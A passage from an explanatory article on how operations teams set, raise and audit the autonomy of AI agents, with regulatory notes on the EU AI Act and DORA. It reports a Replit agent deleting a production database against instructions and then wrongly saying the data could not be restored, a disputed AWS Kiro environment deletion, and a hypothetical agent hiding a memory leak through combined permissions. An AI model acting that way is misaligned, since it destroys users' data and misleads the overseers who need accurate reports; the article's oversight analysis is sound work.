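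The database is at L2 because deleting it can wait until working hours. Letting the agent do it would add risk and save almost no time.

Ghanem also uses consequence, reversibility and time, along with two criteria that are not in the list above. Verifiability is whether a check independent of the agent exists, such as a test that the old release can read the new records. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence what the agent sees. The firewall needs caution because somebody who can make a partner bank's traffic look hostile could get the agent to block the bank.

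Read literally, his rule for combining the criteria lets software take an irreversible action without individual approval if the action is urgent and a good independent check exists. Elsewhere he limits such automation to reversible actions, which is safer. When there is no time for a competent review, he says the policy setter can either permit the action within set limits or not automate it.

### When to raise or lower a level

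Microsoft's *Using AI for tiered cloud platform operation* presents a research vision with three tiers. Software alone handles incidents that follow familiar patterns, generalist operators helped by AI handle those the software can't solve, and experts handle new and complicated ones. Software should pass an incident up when it lacks data, its confidence is too low or the risk is too high. Experts' solutions become troubleshooting guides, monitors and training data for the lower tiers, so software alone may later handle faults that once needed an expert.

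Graduated autonomy instead bases permission on the agent's record. A team approves every action at first and relaxes this requirement as the agent proves reliable. In the payment incident, the tenth memory leak might qualify for Microsoft's automatic tier because the pattern is familiar, but under graduated autonomy the agent itself would first have to handle such leaks well under supervision.

The team should require both conditions, because a familiar fault can call for a dangerous repair, and an agent with an excellent record can meet a fault it has never seen. The team should also limit the new permission to the combination of fault and repair that the agent has proved it can handle.

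A team needs about 300 runs without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1%. If it rolls back four releases a month, collecting that many runs would take more than six years. It can gather evidence faster by replaying old incidents and running drills, but replays and drills are easier than real outages in ways nobody can fully predict. It is usually quicker to make a mistake less harmful, for example by starting with one server, than to prove that mistakes are rare.

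| Evidence | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| About 300 correct runs of the same action, including drills | Consider raising it |
| Engineers approved 300 requests | None, until someone has checked how the actions turned out |
| The undo procedure worked in a recent drill | Necessary before raising it |
| The vendor replaced the model, or the payment records changed format | Return to approval until the agent passes its tests again |
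| The agent tried to act outside its envelope, or did harm that the preview missed | Return to approval the same day |

Lowering an automation level should take much less evidence than raising it, because a mistaken reduction gives engineers some extra approvals to handle, while a mistaken increase can make customers lose their payments.

An automated check counts as evidence only if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem gives a ratio for this:

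*ρ* = share of the agent's own mistakes that the check misses / share of independently planted mistakes that it misses

A ratio near 1 means the agent and the checking model fail independently. If the checking model misses 30% of the agent's wrong diagnoses but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio *ρ* is 3, and the check is much weaker than it appears from its results on planted mistakes. He recommends measuring the ratio separately for each kind of fault, and again after every change of model.

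Audits of finished actions provide the rest of the evidence. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of containing at least one mistake, and raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 149. Auditors therefore do better to review every unusual action, such as one that ran twice or came close to a limit, along with a small random sample of the rest.

Ghanem suggests that, when there are many actions, sampled audits of a well-limited agent will catch more mistakes than having a person approve every action. He labels this a hypothesis, and the arithmetic doesn't clearly support it. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the actions and spots every mistake in them finds 10% of all mistakes, after the harm is done. The testers in the Claude Code experiment did badly, but they blocked 13.6% beforehand. Audits are still valuable because finding one mistake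 can lead to a rule that prevents many similar ones.

### Two deletions

Two incidents involving coding agents show whether these criteria would have helped. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a coding platform whose agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to make any more changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

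Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped a database and called it a "catastrophic failure"* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

All five criteria weigh against letting an agent delete that database by itself. The agent had no reliable way to undo the deletion, the blast radius was the whole application, and nothing was urgent during a freeze. Lemkin had the right policy and repeatedly instructed the agent to follow it, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. As Ghanem points out, the data survived because a platform snapshot made the deletion reversible after the instruction had failed to prevent it.

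Replit in effect set the policy by giving the agent access to production data. A customer trying out a coding tool is unlikely to write an action envelope, so the vendor's defaults matter more than any criteria the customer might apply.

The second incident is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This incident was separate from the DynamoDB outage in October.

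Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The interruption was limited to one region and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

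Both accounts support much the same policy. Deleting a live environment is slow to reverse and was presumably not urgent, so it should have needed a second person's approval, whoever or whatever proposed it. Amazon's new peer review is consistent with that. The wrong permissions explain why the deletion was possible but not why an agent would choose to delete an environment, which would matter to a team deciding how much to trust it. The public accounts also don't establish what the engineer saw before the deletion ran.

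The incident also shows a limit of the criteria. Cost Explorer doesn't move money or serve web pages, so a team could reasonably have judged its blast radius small and given it a permissive policy. Thirteen hours without it was an inconvenience for most customers, and some companies would accept that in return for faster changes.

### How policies fail

A policy has a gap when a situation arises that nobody considered. A payment service's policy may cover releases and restarts but not configuration switches, because the service had none when the team wrote it. If the software permits whatever the policy doesn't forbid, the agent can use a switch added later to turn off fraud checks and reduce latency. A policy that forbids everything it doesn't explicitly allow fails more safely. The agent will wake people for harmless actions that nobody listed, but the policy setter can learn of a gap from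 each call.

A rule can become outdated when the system changes. For example, permission to roll back any payment release less than a day old may have been safe for two years, but it becomes dangerous when a release introduces a record format that the old version can't read. Jim Frey, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that the rules in older AIOps products were fairly static and that people had to change them by hand. Agents adapt better to new situations, but their permissions can become outdated in the same way. An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider each permission. The team can also suspend a permission automatically when something it depends on, such as the record format, changes.

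Permissions can also accumulate until they allow something that nobody would have approved. Suppose the payment team lets the agent silence repetitive alerts in January, restart servers in March and raise memory limits in June. Each permission is sensible on its own, but together they allow the agent to hide a memory leak for weeks by restarting servers, raising their memory limits and silencing the alerts that an engineer would otherwise have seen. Twelve permitted actions make 66 pairs to review, and even reviewing every pair would not be enough here because the problem involves three actions together.

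The same thing happens across teams. If ten teams each let an agent take a tenth of their servers out of service during a fault, a shared network problem could make all ten agents act at the same time. The company would then lose a tenth of its total capacity within minutes, although each team approved only its own share.

Reviewing permissions one at a time won't reveal either problem. Once a quarter, the policy setter should look at everything a single agent can do and work out the worst combination. She also needs limits that apply to all automation together, such as a maximum share of the company's servers out of service at once. Luo and Leon-Garcia's specification partly addresses this by setting limits for the whole application rather than for each agent, but somebody still has to notice the dangerous combination and write the limit.

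Before a team rates a deletion as reversible, it has to check whether a backup exists and whether the agent that can delete the data can also reach the backup. TechTarget mentions a recent case in which an agent deleted a production database along with its backups.

### Staffing the oversight

A policy that requires human review needs people who can do it. Ghanem's conditions for this include scheduled practice without AI, enough time for each decision, and reviewers who are independent of the team that builds or operates the models. He pairs each condition with something a company can measure, such as how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided. He concludes that a reviewer who never overrules an agent known to make mistakes isn't reviewing.

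Rotation limits how long one person watches. Mackworth's participants missed more signals after the first half-hour, so a team that has to watch a long rollback live might change the watcher every 30 minutes. Each handover loses some of what the outgoing watcher knew, so the two watchers should overlap for a few minutes. Over longer periods, engineers can rotate between supervising agents and diagnosing faults themselves.

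Practice without AI needs to be scheduled, because an efficient team will otherwise skip it. Aviation has faced the same problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. An operations team could hide the agent's diagnosis from the engineer for the first ten minutes of one in four minor incidents. The agent would still investigate in the background, so if the engineer gets stuck, customers wait at most ten extra minutes. For serious faults, engineers can practise on recorded incidents instead.

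The person who approves an action or widens an envelope should not benefit from it. A developer whose release is late has a reason to approve it, and a manager with a target for how many incidents are handled automatically has a reason to raise the agent's level. But the payment team knows its own service best, and an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the payment records adds little.

One solution is for an engineer from the payment team to approve individual actions, where knowledge matters most, and for someone outside the team to decide how much the automation may do, where incentives matter more. A company with three engineers can't fully separate these roles, but it could ask someone from finance or customer support to read the list of permissions once a quarter and question any that look excessive.

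None of these staffing rules has been tested in an IT operations team that uses agents. The evidence behind them comes from laboratories, aviation and medicine.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

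These articles don't generally require a person to approve each action, so human-on-the-loop control can comply. They also set no minimum number of mistakes that an overseer must catch. A company could provide a stop button and a trained engineer, and its supervision could still fail the timing test.

Most operations agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, but the recitals, which explain how to read the law, describe these as components that directly protect physical infrastructure or people and property. One example they give is fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. They exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

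| System | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Agent that rolls back payment releases | Probably not high-risk |
| Agent that only blocks hostile network traffic | Not a safety component, if cybersecurity is its sole purpose |
| Software that controls fire alarms in a data centre | High-risk, if it counts as AI |
| AI that assesses how well engineers review requests | Possibly high-risk, as a tool for monitoring and evaluating workers |

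The last row means that, oddly, Article 14 could apply to the AI that checks whether a company's engineers are paying attention but not to the agent those engineers supervise.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply mostly from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

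For the payment service, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act matters sooner. It has applied to banks and payment companies since January 2025, and it covers changes to their computer systems whether or not AI makes them. Companies must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify such changes in a controlled way. Detailed rules under the act also require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. It is less clear whether one approval of an action envelope can cover every rollback the agent later performs, so the head of payments should settle that with the company's lawyers before she lets the agent act at night.
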